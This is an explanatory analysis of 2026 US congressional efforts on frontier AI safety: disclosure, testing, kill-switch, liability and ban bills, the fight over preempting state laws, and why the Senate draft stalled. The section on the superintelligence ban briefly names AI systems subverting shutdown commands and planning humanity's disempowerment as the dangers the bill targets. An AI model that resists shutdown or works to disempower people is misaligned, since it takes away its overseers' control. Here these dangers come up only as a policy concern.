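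Warner told the Senate that the September bill was "as pared down as possible" and that every member he had talked to, in both parties, thought Congress needed to act. He worried that if Congress failed on safety, it might also miss its chance to deal with jobs, liability and national security. Brian Schatz of Hawaii, a co-sponsor, argued for mandatory standards because AI companies were "rolling toward the biggest IPOs in human history" and would put shareholders first. Andy Kim of New Jersey said the bill could be part of a broader effort to keep AI under control.

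Cruz objected, which stopped the bill. He said he shared concerns about AI safety and was still working with Thune and Klobuchar on catastrophic risk. He argued that Warner's bill gave the board and the Commerce Department too much authority, and he wanted a role for "independent judges". He also said that federal standards must deal with the "patchwork" of state laws, and called AI an economic and ideological race with China.

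Finally, Cruz said Congress should not legislate "hastily or in a closed manner". His objection to haste was fair, since the bill did not yet have a number and unanimous consent would have passed it without a markup or a chance to amend it on the floor. But his own draft was still unpublished, which weakened his objection to closed lawmaking.

Cruz's complaint about the Commerce Department was also awkward because his own draft, as Rozen described it, would give the commerce secretary new powers over developers. The difference may have been the role of the courts. If Cruz wanted the government to have to persuade a judge before it stopped a model, a company would be better protected from an official with a grudge. But he did not explain how this would work or how quickly a judge could act.

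Warner's bill would not have become law even if it had passed the Senate, since the House had no plans to act on AI before the election. But the request made a Republican publicly oppose the bill on the same day his party's leaders were praising self-regulation. Two days later, Warner promised to keep pushing for it (Belmore, 2026, *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill after Republican objection blocks it*).

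### Sanders and Casar: a ban on superintelligence

Bernie Sanders and Greg Casar announced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act on September 3, five days before Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic. The bill would permanently forbid anyone to develop or deploy superintelligent AI, and would pause other advanced AI development until a new federal regulator had set rules and a process for reviewing models. MeriTalk, which covers government technology, reported that the regulator would be a cabinet-level agency.

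The penalties are the harshest in any of these proposals. The OECD's *US Lawmakers Propose Ban and Criminal Penalties for Superintelligent AI Development* (2026), an AI-generated summary, lists a maximum sentence of 20 years in prison. Gizmodo's *Bernie Sanders Calls for Global Ban on AI ‘Superintelligence’* compares the penalties with those for illegally developing nuclear weapons.

*The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, by Sanders and Casar, counts a system as superintelligent if it can "match or exceed" human performance across a broad range of tasks, or if someone could easily modify it to do so. This definition is very broad for a crime that carries a long prison sentence, which needs a clear one. Matching humans is also a much lower bar than the usual one for superintelligence. A prosecutor could argue that the leading models of 2026 already qualified, which would extend a ban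 meant for future technology to current products.

A system also counts if it could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity, including by undermining the US government. This criterion is much closer to what the sponsors fear, but a laboratory cannot safely test for it by letting a model try. Gizmodo also quotes Sanders's office on "dangerous abilities like subverting shutdown commands". A ban based on such specific abilities would be easier to enforce because testers can look for them in a closed environment.

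The sponsors say they want to stop companies from building "machines humans cannot control" (*Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, Sen. Bernie Sanders's office). If such machines are possible, licensing them makes little sense, and a broad definition is the cautious choice. To address the worry that China would continue development, the bill also directs the United States to seek international agreements against superintelligence, though the American ban would not wait for them.

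When the sponsors announced the bill, they had not released its full text, and it was unclear how many members would support it. According to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026), the bill showed that Sanders saw an audience for much more aggressive rules, even if it didn't pass. With Republicans in control of both chambers and Trump calling fears of AI a hoax, the bill had no realistic chance of passing in 2026.

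### The October proposals and the right to sue

On October 7 two more Democratic proposals appeared. One was Cantwell's framework for dealing with catastrophic risks, built around federal testing. It was a plan for legislation, so it contained no duties or penalties that Congress could vote on, but Senate negotiators could see from it what Cantwell might want in return for her support.

On the same day, a House Democrat released draft legislation to make it easier for people harmed by AI systems to sue the developers for damages, according to Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms*. The idea already had some support from both parties. Hawley and Dick Durbin, an Illinois Democrat, had introduced the AI LEAD Act, which would let businesses and consumers sue developers and deployers in federal court for harm their systems cause. The bill would also require foreign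 developers to name an agent in the United States to receive legal papers. In September, Hawley said he was planning another bill on AI companies' liability.

An advantage of lawsuits is that victims can bring them even if the commerce secretary is unwilling to act. Hugging Face, for example, could sue OpenAI for its costs even if the administration thought OpenAI had done nothing wrong. Liability also gives companies a reason to be careful about dangers that no regulator has thought of.

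Lawsuits would do little about a catastrophe that no company could pay for. Developers also worry that unpredictable damages will discourage them from releasing useful products. Cynthia Lummis, a Wyoming Republican, proposed protecting AI developers from some civil suits if they met certain conditions. Supporters of liability can answer that a developer who pays for the harm it causes has a better reason to prevent it. This argument is convincing for ordinary accidents but less so for catastrophes, so a liability law would work best alongside testing or shutdown powers.

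Another bill would help companies slow down together. Rivals that agree to hold back their products risk breaking antitrust law. The Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act, with sponsors from both parties in both chambers, would protect companies that share information about AI security risks or jointly delay a high-risk model to reduce them. They would have to give written notice first. The bill would remove one obstacle to the joint slowdown that Amodei wanted, but a company could still refuse to join or back out later.

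### The proposals by legal tool

| Legal tool | Proposal | What it would do | Who would act on a breach or danger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disclosure | FRONTIER Act | Public safety frameworks and model reports; incident reports within 72 hours | US attorney general and participating state attorneys general |
| Disclosure | AI Safety Board bill | Incident reports within 30 days, or 72 hours for imminent national security threats | AI Safety Board, in the Commerce Department |
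| Testing | AI Risk Evaluation Act | Compulsory participation in a federal testing program before deployment | Energy Department |
| Testing | AI Safety Board bill | Government access to models 45 days before release | AI Safety Board |
| Testing | FRONTIER Act | Regular assessments of the largest developers by licensed private verifiers | US attorney general and participating state attorneys general |
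| Testing | Cantwell's framework | A federal role in testing for catastrophic risks | Left to future legislation |
| Shutdown power | FRONTIER Act | Temporary orders against development, release or internal use | Commerce secretary |
| Shutdown power | AI Kill Switch Act | A required off switch, and orders to use it after an incident | Homeland security secretary |
| Liability | AI LEAD Act and the October House draft | Lawsuits for damages against developers | People and, under the AI LEAD Act, businesses that suffer harm |
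| Ban | Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | A permanent ban on superintelligence and a pause on other advanced AI | Federal prosecutors, with a new agency to write the rules |

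## The dispute over state AI laws

Two senators could agree on every duty in a safety bill and still vote on opposite sides because they disagree about preempting state laws. One might want the national rule on reporting incidents to be the only rule, while the other might refuse to stop California from demanding faster reports. At an event in March 2026, Kat Cammack, a Florida Republican, predicted that preemption would be "one of the most difficult things that we navigate", NPR reported.

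Knapp noted that by early August Illinois had joined California and New York in passing a law on frontier models. The Illinois law requires similar disclosures, as well as outside audits.

### Floors and ceilings

The federal minimum wage is a floor. Employers must pay at least that much, but a state can require them to pay more. If it were a ceiling, no state could go higher. A federal law that doesn't mention state law usually works much like a floor. State rules stay in force unless a company cannot obey both them and the federal law, or they would defeat the federal law's purpose.

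Under California's SB 53, one of the laws at stake, large developers must publish a safety framework, and developers must publish a report on each new frontier model. They must also report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The Future of Privacy Forum notes that the law's whistleblower rules require companies to tell employees their rights and give them a way to raise concerns anonymously.

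Suppose Congress enacted the duties in the FRONTIER Act, the House bill by Obernolte and Trahan, including its 72-hour deadline for incident reports. If the act set only minimum requirements, all of California's duties would remain in force. A company would have to meet the shorter deadline, usually the federal one, but California's 24-hour rule would still apply when lives were at risk. California could also shorten its ordinary deadline to two days the following year.

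Section 9 of the act, as introduced in the U.S. House of Representatives, would forbid states to adopt or enforce laws that put "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in three areas: disclosures about catastrophic risk, outside audits and verification, and incident reporting. California could no longer enforce its rules on safety frameworks, model reports or incidents. Its whistleblower protections would probably survive, because retaliation against employees is not one of the three areas.

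California might argue that a state duty identical to a federal one is not "new". But the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office names SB 53 and the New York and Illinois laws as examples of what the clause targets.

Californians would lose little at first once the federal rules were in effect, because the federal duties resemble the state ones, the ordinary deadline for incident reports would be shorter, and state attorneys general could enforce the federal rules. They would lose more later if the 72-hour deadline proved too long, because California could not shorten it and everyone would have to wait for Congress to act.

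### The moratorium, the defense bill and the White House framework

In May 2025 the House passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most of their AI laws for ten years. Public Citizen, a consumer advocacy group, counted at least 200 state laws the moratorium would have blocked, from bans on deepfakes to rules for self-driving vehicles, according to Bloomberg Government's *State Policymakers On Guard Against Future Federal AI Preemption* (2025). The House offered no federal rules in their place. Marjorie Taylor Greene, a Georgia Republican who had voted for the bill, said afterward that she had not known it contained the moratorium, which she called "a violation of state rights".

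In the Senate, Cruz wanted to pass the moratorium through reconciliation, the budget procedure that avoids the 60-vote rule. To make the moratorium qualify, he turned it into a condition for federal money (The Texas Tribune, 2025). The condition backfired. The bill contained $500 million for AI deployment, but opponents warned that states that regulated AI could lose their share of a $42 billion broadband program, according to Axios.

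Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee was the loudest Republican critic of the moratorium. Her state had passed a law to protect musicians from AI imitations of their voices. Andrews's *US Senate abandons proposed state AI law as compromise falls through* reports that she and Cruz agreed on a five-year version with exceptions for laws on children's online safety and people's images and likenesses. Advocacy groups said a loophole would still endanger Tennessee's protections. Blackburn abandoned the deal and joined Cantwell in an amendment to remove the moratorium. The Senate adopted the amendment 99 to 1 on July 1, 2025, with only Thom Tillis opposed.

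That margin exaggerates the opposition, since Cruz voted to remove his own provision once it was clear it would fail. Privacy Daily's *State Lawmakers Renew Bipartisan AI Effort After Moratorium Fails in Senate* (2025) counted at least four Republicans on record against the moratorium the night before: Blackburn, Susan Collins, Josh Hawley and Rand Paul. If all 47 Democrats joined them, the amendment to remove it had 51 votes. The moratorium may have fallen short by very few votes, and nearly all the other senators then had good reason not to defend an unpopular measure that was going to fail.

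Trump tried again in the fall, declaring in November that the country "MUST have one Federal Standard" (WLF 2026). House Republicans then tried to attach a ban on state AI rules to the annual defense bill. In early December Steve Scalise, the House majority leader, conceded that the bill was not the "best place" for it. Transformer's *Another preemption defeat shows the AI industry is fighting a losing battle* pointed out that neither attempt included a meaningful federal standard. Later that month Trump signed an executive order calling for a "minimally burdensome national standard", but an order cannot override state laws by itself, so he still needed Congress.

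In March 2026 the White House sent Congress a framework for AI legislation that included a recommendation to preempt state laws. Michael Kratsios, the president's science and technology adviser, said he wanted a bill on Trump's desk that year. But Axios' *White House AI rollout exposes widening rift* described the framework as a loose playbook, and Republicans disagreed about what the bill should include. Hawley wanted to ban AI chatbots for minors, while others preferred lighter rules based on transparency and parental controls. They were also split over how to protect artists whose work AI companies use for training. These disagreements left it unclear what would replace any state laws that Congress overrode.

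Blackburn had become a sponsor of preemption. By June she and the White House were working on a package that would override some state AI laws in return for the Senate's Kids Online Safety Act, age verification, and a bill against unauthorized AI copies of people's voices and likenesses. Her spokesperson told Axios that the package was not "blanket pre-emption". Trump discussed it with her and Cruz on July 20 but did not give it final endorsement. Blackburn was also running for governor of Tennessee, and Duball observed that if she won, she might pursue the kind of state laws she was now trying to limit.

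### The clauses on offer in 2026

After two defeats, supporters of preemption began offering federal rules in exchange for it. The proposals on frontier AI differed in how many state laws they would override and for how long.

| Proposal | State laws it would block | What states would keep | Duration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Great American AI Act (June draft) | Laws "specifically regulating" the development of any AI model | General laws, rules on AI after deployment, and remedies such as product liability | Three years |
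| FRONTIER Act (July) | New duties for developers on catastrophic-risk disclosure, outside audits or incident reporting | General laws, rules for businesses and people using AI, protections for minors, and rules for state agencies | No end date |
| Senate draft, as Rozen reported it | Enforcement of state laws on certain AI risks | Not reported | Not reported |
| A federal floor | Only rules weaker than the federal minimum | All stricter laws | Not applicable |

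The scope of the June draft's clause depended on the word "development", which covered everything a developer does to a model before deployment, including training it and deciding whether it is safe enough to release. *Frequently Asked Questions* (2026), from the office of Rep. Lori Trahan, said the draft would "federalize" the frontier laws of California, New York and Illinois, and "preempt" a California law that makes developers publish summaries of their training data. Roll Call found that the draft itself did not distinguish between federalizing and preempting state laws. State attorneys general would have helped enforce the federal version of the frontier laws, but the states could not have kept their own.

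Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, argued that the clause would reach much further than its sponsors suggested. Bullock, a legal researcher who supports federal rules for frontier AI, expected courts to judge a state law by its practical effect rather than its wording. In *National Meat Association v. Harris*, the Supreme Court struck down California's ban on selling meat from inhumanely treated pigs because the ban worked as a command to slaughterhouses, which federal law prevented the state from regulating.

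By the same reasoning, the June clause would also override a state law regulating the sale of a chatbot if the company could comply only by retraining the model. Bullock thought the clause would almost certainly override a Texas law against developing AI systems to make child sexual abuse material, and might override many state laws on chatbots and children. He said a one-to-one exchange, in which Congress replaced only the states' frontier laws, would be a "very reasonable compromise".

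The FRONTIER Act came much closer to that exchange. It names the subjects that states could not regulate, and expressly preserves laws that protect minors from AI. It also leaves more room for strict state laws than the word "ceiling" suggests. For example, California could probably still require an off switch, because that is not a matter of disclosure, auditing or incident reporting. Governor Newsom had vetoed a bill with that requirement two years earlier.

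Another fault in the new clause is that it would take effect on enactment, while large developers would have a year to publish the safety frameworks that the act requires. California might therefore have to stop enforcing its own framework rule months before the federal one applied. The sponsors could fix this by keeping state duties in force until the matching federal ones begin.

A second problem is how the clause applies to dangerous models below the act's computing threshold. It stops states from requiring certain disclosures about catastrophic risk from "an AI model", but the act defines catastrophic risk in terms of frontier models. A court would have to decide whether a state could demand a safety report on a smaller model that the federal rules did not cover.

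Reports on the Senate draft did not describe how much state law it would override. If it overrode state laws on catastrophic risk, developers might no longer have to publish the safety frameworks that SB 53 requires. Rozen's sources described a duty of care and a power to demand proof, but no duty to tell the public anything. The public might then learn less than it does now, even if the commerce secretary learned more than California currently does.

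Cynthia Lummis, the Wyoming Republican, told Semafor during the fight over the defense bill that there should be a national standard but that states should be able to go further. The 20 organizations that wrote to Senate leaders in September also asked for this kind of federal floor. It would avoid the risk of weakening state laws, but companies would still have to follow several sets of rules.

### The cost of fifty rulebooks

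Nathan Leamer, who runs an advocacy group affiliated with the super PAC Leading the Future, told Semafor that states had produced about 1,200 AI proposals and laws, and that start-ups could not keep up. A small company that sells hiring software in every state has reason to worry about conflicting rules. But Leamer's total includes bills that may never pass and covers every kind of AI.

Frontier developers faced only three comparable state laws, and Bullock describes their transparency requirements as "substantially identical". New York and Illinois require incident reports within 72 hours, so a company that meets their deadline will usually meet California's too. Very few start-ups train models with more than 10^26 operations. The complaint about fifty different sets of state rules is therefore most convincing for ordinary AI products, whose regulation the FRONTIER Act's clause would mostly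 leave to the states.

Knapp argued that California and the states copying it were creating a "de-facto national standard" rather than a patchwork. Kovacevich, of the industry group Chamber of Progress, saw much the same trend but complained to NPR of "a creep of blue state laws". If they are right, companies already face nearly uniform rules, and the real dispute is over whether California should set them. Kovacevich has a point, since people in Texas use models built under California's rules but have no vote there. Congress could answer that objection with a national law, which would not have to stop states from adding to it.

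The case for a single standard becomes stronger when states move from disclosure to audits. A company can send one report to three governments, but it may have to pay for three audits if each state has its own rules for auditors. By September, California was moving toward audits. LaCasse reported that Newsom had signed one law requiring a state agency to designate private organizations to assess frontier models, and another creating a registry of AI auditors.

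Bullock also doubts that states can supervise auditors well. In Illinois the AI company chooses and pays its auditor, and the law gives the state no explicit power to write detailed rules, so auditors might compete to be the least demanding. California has a similar problem with published frameworks. Elon Musk's xAI can comply with SB 53 by describing its safety practices in general terms, and the state has no realistic way to make it give more detail. A federal department could set minimum standards for both audits and frameworks. This is a better reason for national rules than the number of bills in state legislatures, but it holds only if the department is willing to use its powers. Bullock noted that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had generally been skeptical about AI safety concerns.

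### The risk of trading strong laws for weak ones

Brad Carson, the president of the advocacy group ARI, said the June draft would turn the existing floor of state laws into a federal ceiling, and called this a "generational mistake". Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI said a national standard "should protect at least as much as it preempts".

By that test the June draft did badly. On Bullock's reading, it would have overridden state laws on children and chatbots without replacing them with anything comparable. It would also have partly overridden a California law on watermarking AI-generated images, audio and video, and replaced it with voluntary standards. The FRONTIER Act does much better. It replaces state rules on frontier models with similar federal ones, and adds licensed verifiers for the largest companies and emergency orders to stop a dangerous model. Someone who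 cares mainly about catastrophic risk could reasonably prefer it to the three state laws if the sponsors closed the gap before the Act's duties begin.

Congress has found it much harder than states to pass AI laws, so a federal ceiling could remain in place after newer models have made it inadequate. Trahan's office said the June draft's three-year limit would force Congress "to remain engaged". Congress might still let the law expire without replacing it, but states would at least regain their powers. Until then, they could not pass stronger laws, even if new dangers called for them.

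The FRONTIER Act's sponsors dropped the time limit when they narrowed the clause. That gives companies more certainty but removes the pressure on Congress to keep the rules up to date. The sponsors could have narrowed the clause and kept a time limit, which would have been easier to defend than either version. Trahan's co-sponsors were less worried about what states would lose. Scott Peters, a California Democrat, praised the bill for setting uniform standards "instead of a fifty-state patchwork", according to Rep. Jay Obernolte's office.

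### Republicans who sided with the states

Republicans usually prefer to leave regulation to the states, and many saw no reason to treat AI differently. Just before the Senate vote in 2025, 17 Republican governors led by Sarah Huckabee Sanders of Arkansas urged senators to drop the moratorium. Insurance Journal's *Senate Debates Whether to Adopt Revised State AI Regulation Ban* (2025) reported that they wanted states to remain "laboratories of democracy". Forty state attorneys general and legislators from all 50 states also opposed the moratorium, according to Inside Privacy's *Senate nixes state AI enforcement moratorium for now*.

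These Republicans mostly wanted to protect their own states' laws on children, artists and consumers. Daniel Cochrane of the conservative Institute for Family Studies told NPR that Republican states such as Texas, Florida and Utah had been "leading the charge" to hold technology companies accountable while Congress did little. The FRONTIER Act might satisfy someone with that concern, because its exception for minors protects state rules on age verification, parental controls and sexual content.

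An exception does not satisfy a Republican who thinks Congress should not restrict the states at all. Supporters of preemption can reply that a developer trains a frontier model once and offers it nationwide, so one state's rule on training affects people in the other 49. That is a good argument for national rules on how companies build models but a weaker one for a general ban on state AI laws, because a state can regulate how its own schools or employers use a model without changing the product for anyone else. NPR reported that Scalise and other House Republican leaders nonetheless supported broad bans, which put them at odds with many Republican governors.

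### Why preemption both won and lost votes

Many Republicans saw little need for new duties on AI companies, but preemption gave them a reason to accept some, because it would free the companies from some state laws in return. Obernolte had supported the 2025 moratorium, which offered almost nothing in exchange, and then spent months looking for a Democrat who would co-sponsor a preemption bill. According to Bullock, Trahan accepted preemption because the hacking abilities of Anthropic's Mythos had persuaded her that federal rules were urgent.

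Many Democrats considered this a bad exchange because state laws were already in force, while the federal rules would depend on an administration that opposed strong regulation. Democrats who cooperated also faced pressure from groups that generally supported AI safety laws. ARI ran advertisements in Trahan's home state, Massachusetts, urging her to oppose a ban on state AI laws. Knapp wrote that more than 250 state lawmakers opposed federal efforts to override their work.

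Narrowing the clause could bring some Democrats back, but it also made preemption less valuable to Republicans. A clause that overrides only three similar laws on frontier models saves companies little money and leaves in place most of the patchwork of state laws that Leamer complained about. A broad clause would be worth much more to the industry but would require much larger concessions from Democrats.

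While Congress argued, California kept passing AI laws, so Democrats who were content with state regulation could wait. As more states acted, companies that wanted relief from state laws had more to gain from a deal, but Democrats would also have to give up more.

Knapp suggested that Congress leave preemption out and judge a federal framework by whether it improves oversight of advanced AI. That would remove one of the main Democratic objections, but the bill's supporters would then have to win over Republicans. A preemption bill with united Republican support would need only 7 Democratic senators, while a bill without preemption that all 47 Democrats supported would need 13 Republicans. Hawley and Lummis might be among them, but Cruz had insisted in September that federal standards address the "patchwork" of state laws. A bill without preemption would also have to pass a House whose Republican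 leaders favored broad limits on state laws, and then go to a president who had been demanding a single federal standard for almost a year.

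## Why the Senate draft was seen as the only bill with a chance before 2027, and why it stalled

A compromise on state laws would have removed only one obstacle to a bill. On September 10, two days after Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, Gold reported in Semafor that unnamed sources considered the Senate draft "the only viable option to stand a chance before 2027". They thought the three senators might introduce it as early as the next week. A day later, in an article about Cantwell's concerns, Gold called the draft "the most likely vehicle for action this year".

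The second description is weaker, because the bill most likely to pass can still have competitors. Neither description meant that the draft would pass, since a bill can have better prospects than all its rivals and still be unlikely to pass. In June, Semafor's *AI lobbying intensifies around unlikely deal* had called the ingredients of an agreement before November "highly challenging but not impossible". The sources may also have had a motive for describing the draft this way, since people who want a bill to pass can pressure the undecided by saying that nothing else will.

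### The conditions for becoming law

Gold did not report the sources' reasons, but the rules of Congress suggest what they were. To become law before January, a bill needed a committee chair willing to hold a markup, time on the Senate floor, 60 votes for cloture, passage by the House, the president's signature, and enough days to complete all these steps.

The Senate draft stood out because Cruz, who controlled the Commerce Committee's agenda, and Thune, who controlled the floor, were both working on it. The sponsors of every other proposal had to win over one or both of them. Thune also knew the subject well, having chaired the Commerce Committee before joining the leadership.

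Even so, neither man had promised a vote. Cruz told Roll Call on September 15 that his committee was "working hard" on a possible AI markup, but that the question was whether "we get bipartisan agreement". Republicans had a majority on the committee and could have approved the draft without any Democrats, but that would have achieved little because the bill needed Democratic votes on the Senate floor.

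The draft needed seven Democrats for cloture if every Republican supported it, and one more for each Republican who did not. If 20 Republicans refused, it needed 27 of the 47 Democrats. Klobuchar was the only Democrat publicly known to be negotiating the text. On September 23 she was still looking for Democratic co-sponsors, including Cantwell and Chris Coons of Delaware, according to *Thune believes Trump is willing to listen on AI guardrails* (Kight, 2026).

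Klobuchar was looking for Democratic supporters while others in her party were asking for much more. Gold mentioned Sanders's proposed ban on superintelligence and a five-step plan from Ro Khanna, a California Democrat in the House. Khanna wanted the government to certify new models, companies to face liability and criminal penalties, and Congress to create a new agency. A Democratic senator who signed on to a bill with Cruz could expect criticism for settling for too little.

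In the House, the draft had no publicly known sponsor. Speaker Johnson was not completely opposed to legislation. He said on September 14 that "we may need to do something," but added that guardrails already existed and that corporate responsibility was a big part of the answer. The next day he said the companies could regulate themselves. The House also had its own bipartisan bill, the FRONTIER Act, whose sponsors had no obvious reason to drop it for a Senate bill they might not have seen.

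It was also doubtful that Trump would sign the bill, although Thune was more hopeful than the president's posts about a "hoax" suggested. Thune told Kight that he had spoken to Trump privately a few weeks earlier and that Trump was "not really dug in" against guardrails. He thought Trump was partly reacting to "paranoia and noise around the subject" and would rather have companies work out how to secure their systems than have Congress or the administration do it.

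Thune knew Trump's views firsthand, but he was also promoting a bill and had reason to sound optimistic. Even if he read Trump correctly, the president still had little reason to sign a bill that put a legal duty on the companies. The draft's supporters could not show anything close to the two-thirds majorities needed to override a veto.

### The days left

On July 21 the two chambers had 33 shared working days left in 2026, by Duball's count. When Congress came back on September 14, the House had four days left before its members went home to campaign. Some House Democrats asked Johnson to delay the recess until lawmakers passed AI safeguards (CBS News, *As AI rhetoric heats up, Congress stalls on action*, 2026). House Republican leaders gave no sign that they would delay it. Jay Obernolte, the lead Republican on the FRONTIER Act, doubted that more weeks in session would be "the catalyst"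 (Kight, Nichols and Santaliz, *Thune sees role for Congress on AI*, 2026).

Four days were too few for a contested bill, and there was no finished text. Even with one, if Thune had skipped the committee and asked the Senate to take it up on Monday, September 14, the first cloture vote would normally have come on Wednesday. Opponents could then have prolonged the debate into Thursday, and the second cloture vote, on the bill itself, would have come the following week, after the House had left.

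Passing a law before 2027 therefore meant passing it in the lame-duck session, unless nobody objected to it. John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, planned to try the faster route on September 16 by asking for unanimous consent for a bill requiring an AI "kill switch". Companies would control the switch, whereas Lieu and Moran's House bill would let the government order a company to use it. Kennedy told Everett and Gold (2026), in *Congress’ AI safety window is closing*, that an AI bill "would be impossible" before the midterms and probably in the lame-duck session as well. He was promoting his own bill as the only practical one, so he had a reason to be pessimistic about the others, but he was right that there was little time to pass them.

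The end of the year also brought the risk of a pocket veto. A president has ten days, not counting Sundays, to sign or veto a bill. If he does neither, the bill becomes law while Congress is in session, but it dies if Congress has adjourned for good, and Congress cannot override this. Since the old Congress ends on January 3, Trump could have blocked a bill that reached him after about December 22 by leaving it unsigned. Supporters who hoped to override an ordinary veto would have needed to send him the bill even earlier.

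### How the proposals scored

The table scores each proposal on the evidence that was public in September. "Partly" means someone with power over that step had shown interest or offered conditional help. "No" means there was no public sign that the proposal had met the condition. All the proposals had equally little time left, so the last column shows whether the sponsors had a text ready.

| Proposal | Willing Senate chair | Senate floor time | 60 votes | House passage | President's signature | Text ready |
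|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Senate draft | Partly | Partly | No | No | No | No |
| FRONTIER Act | No | No | No | Partly | No | Yes |
| AI Risk Evaluation Act (Hawley and Blumenthal) | No | No | No | No | No | Yes |
| AI Kill Switch Act (Lieu and Moran) | No | No | No | Partly | No | Yes |
| Kennedy's kill switch bill | No | No | No | No | No | Partly |
| AI Safety Board bill (Warner) | No | No | No | No | No | Partly |
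| AI LEAD Act (Hawley and Durbin) | No | No | No | No | No | Yes |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | No | No | No | No | No | No |
| Blackburn's package | Partly | No | No | No | Partly | Partly |

The two House bills are rated "partly" for House passage because both had Republican sponsors, though neither had a vote scheduled. *Sen.John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday*, by Stanciuc (2026), found no timetable for a vote on the Kennedy, Hawley or Sanders bills.

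Blackburn's package did about as well as the Senate draft. Duball notes that Politico described Cruz as wary of its chances in the Senate, but that Punchbowl later reported he would back it. Trump had also shown interest, without endorsing it. But the package was about children's safety, artists' rights and state laws, so someone asked in September which bill could deal with catastrophic risks would have had little reason to mention it.

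Because a bill that fails even one condition does not become law, it is more useful to ask who could fix each failure than to add up the scores. The Senate draft had no finished text, but the senators writing it could finish it and take it through committee and onto the floor without persuading another chair or leader. Hawley and Blumenthal had a finished bill but could not make Thune call a vote on it. On that reasoning, the draft had the best chance of any safety bill. But the senators writing it had no comparable control over the House or the president, so calling it "viable" overstated its chances.

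### Whether a must-pass bill could have carried it

Another route was to attach the draft to a bill that Congress felt obliged to pass, especially the annual defense authorization act. Members who disliked the addition would then have had to accept it or vote against the whole defense bill, and Trump would have had to sign or veto the whole bill. Attaching the draft could therefore have helped it get floor time, 60 votes in the Senate, passage in the House and Trump's signature.

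But it is also easy to keep something out of a defense bill. A small group of leaders and committee chairs usually negotiates the final version, and a few determined opponents can make an unrelated addition more trouble than it is worth. In late 2024, lawmakers hoped to add several AI bills to must-pass legislation, including Cantwell's Future of AI Innovation Act, which had support from both parties and from industry. Axios' *Capitol Hill's AI flops in review* (2024) attributes their failure to a few Senate Republicans, including Cruz, who saw the bills as an extension of the Biden administration's approach. A year later, House Republicans could not get preemption into the defense bill either.

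In 2026 Cruz would have needed from others the cooperation he had refused two years earlier. Johnson, who saw no need for a law, could have blocked the draft by refusing to cooperate, as Cruz had. Even if Johnson had consented, leaders could not have attached a bill while the people drafting it still disagreed about what it should say.

A bill on electricity costs was a less obvious way to pass AI safety rules. Thune left open a Senate vote on a version of the Ratepayer Protection Act, a House bill meant to keep data centers from raising other customers' power bills. Senators could in theory have added AI safety rules to it, though nobody is known to have proposed this. The House would have had to approve the change, and supporters of the electricity measure might have feared that both would fail.

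### The talks from July to September

In July, Cruz was reportedly considering a markup of AI bills on July 29, but by July 21 he had not scheduled one. On July 30, Whitford reported that Klobuchar had promised to advance a bill right after the August recess.

A disagreement with Anthropic may explain why the senators had nothing to introduce before the recess. Newsquawk, relaying reporting by Punchbowl, wrote that Thune, Cruz and Klobuchar had been close to proposing a bill when the company's objections put the agreement on hold. The undated item appears to have been online by July 30, but headlines next to it are from October 23. The July date fits Gold's September 11 headline about disagreements having "reemerged", though that could refer to other disputes. If the item is from October, the senators came close to a deal after the September standstill, and the talks were going better than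 their public statements suggested.

The September warnings gave the negotiators a reason to hurry. Amodei called Thune about AI safety before publishing his September 12 essay, and they also discussed Thune's bill. Thune spoke to Klobuchar about the bill that Saturday night. On Monday he told reporters that "Congress has a job to do" and that he was working with Cruz to reintroduce the bill "hopefully soon". The same morning, *AI risk warnings belie lack of consensus in Congress* (Gold and Wu, 2026) reported that the talks could advance that week and that OpenAI was their strongest supporter.

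By Tuesday, Thune sounded much less sure. He told Roll Call that the bill was the "right approach", but that "with everything going on right now" he would have to see whether it "gets any traction". John Barrasso of Wyoming, the majority whip, was more discouraging. He did not see "a solution to the point that it's going to have a vote", citing the short work period and other priorities. His doubts were a bad sign for the bill, even with Thune's name on it, because a whip's job is to know how the party's senators will vote.

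On Wednesday, six days after Gold's sources called the draft the only viable option, Everett and Gold wrote that the window for action before the midterms was "essentially shut". The two reports are compatible, since the earlier one was about the rest of the year and the later one about the weeks before the election. But the bill that was supposed to appear that week did not, and on September 23 Kight reported that Thune had still not reintroduced it.

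On September 29 Cruz and Klobuchar confirmed that the talks were at a standstill and that the committee would not act before the election. "We don't yet have bipartisan agreement on that bill," Cruz told Everett and Gold, so any markup would have to wait for the lame-duck session. He said he was frustrated. It was unclear whether the senators could even introduce a bipartisan bill before the election. Their article appeared hours before Trump announced his voluntary accord with the AI companies, so the accord cannot have caused the standstill, though it may have made it easier to leave the talks stalled.

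### Why the talks stalled

Barrasso cited a lack of time, which explains well why the Senate didn't vote in September, but not why the senators never introduced the bill. Introducing it would have taken no floor time and would have let other members and the public comment on the text during the campaign. Sponsors sometimes hold a bill back because they don't want to defend unfinished wording, but if that happened here, the bill stalled because of its wording.

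Cruz's explanation, the lack of bipartisan agreement, is true but does not say what the two sides disagreed about. Thune was more specific. He told Kight that Democrats had two main sticking points:

- The bill would let companies choose whether to have their models tested before release, and Democrats wanted to make testing mandatory.
- Cantwell wanted the Commerce Department to have rulemaking authority over AI, and Thune feared that this could give the executive branch too much power.

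Rulemaking authority would let the department turn a duty to take "reasonable steps" into binding requirements, such as particular tests before release.

Both sides had good arguments on this point. Someone has to keep the rules up to date, but Howard Lutnick, who had sent Anthropic the June letter on export controls, would have been in charge. Cantwell wanted a power that an administration she distrusted would be the first to use, and might not use at all unless the law set deadlines. Thune resisted a power that a president of his own party would hold for the next two years. On September 29 Cruz made a similar complaint about the authority that Warner's bill would give the department.

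Thune's concern is hard to reconcile with Rozen's earlier reports that the negotiators wanted the commerce secretary to be able to send auditors and the government to be able to block releases. The negotiators may have moved away from those powers by late September. Thune may instead have been describing text from his older bill with Klobuchar, since Kight treated that bill and the draft as the same effort. Or the draft may have combined voluntary testing for every new model with a power to investigate particular ones. Nobody outside the talks could tell which explanation was right while the text remained secret.

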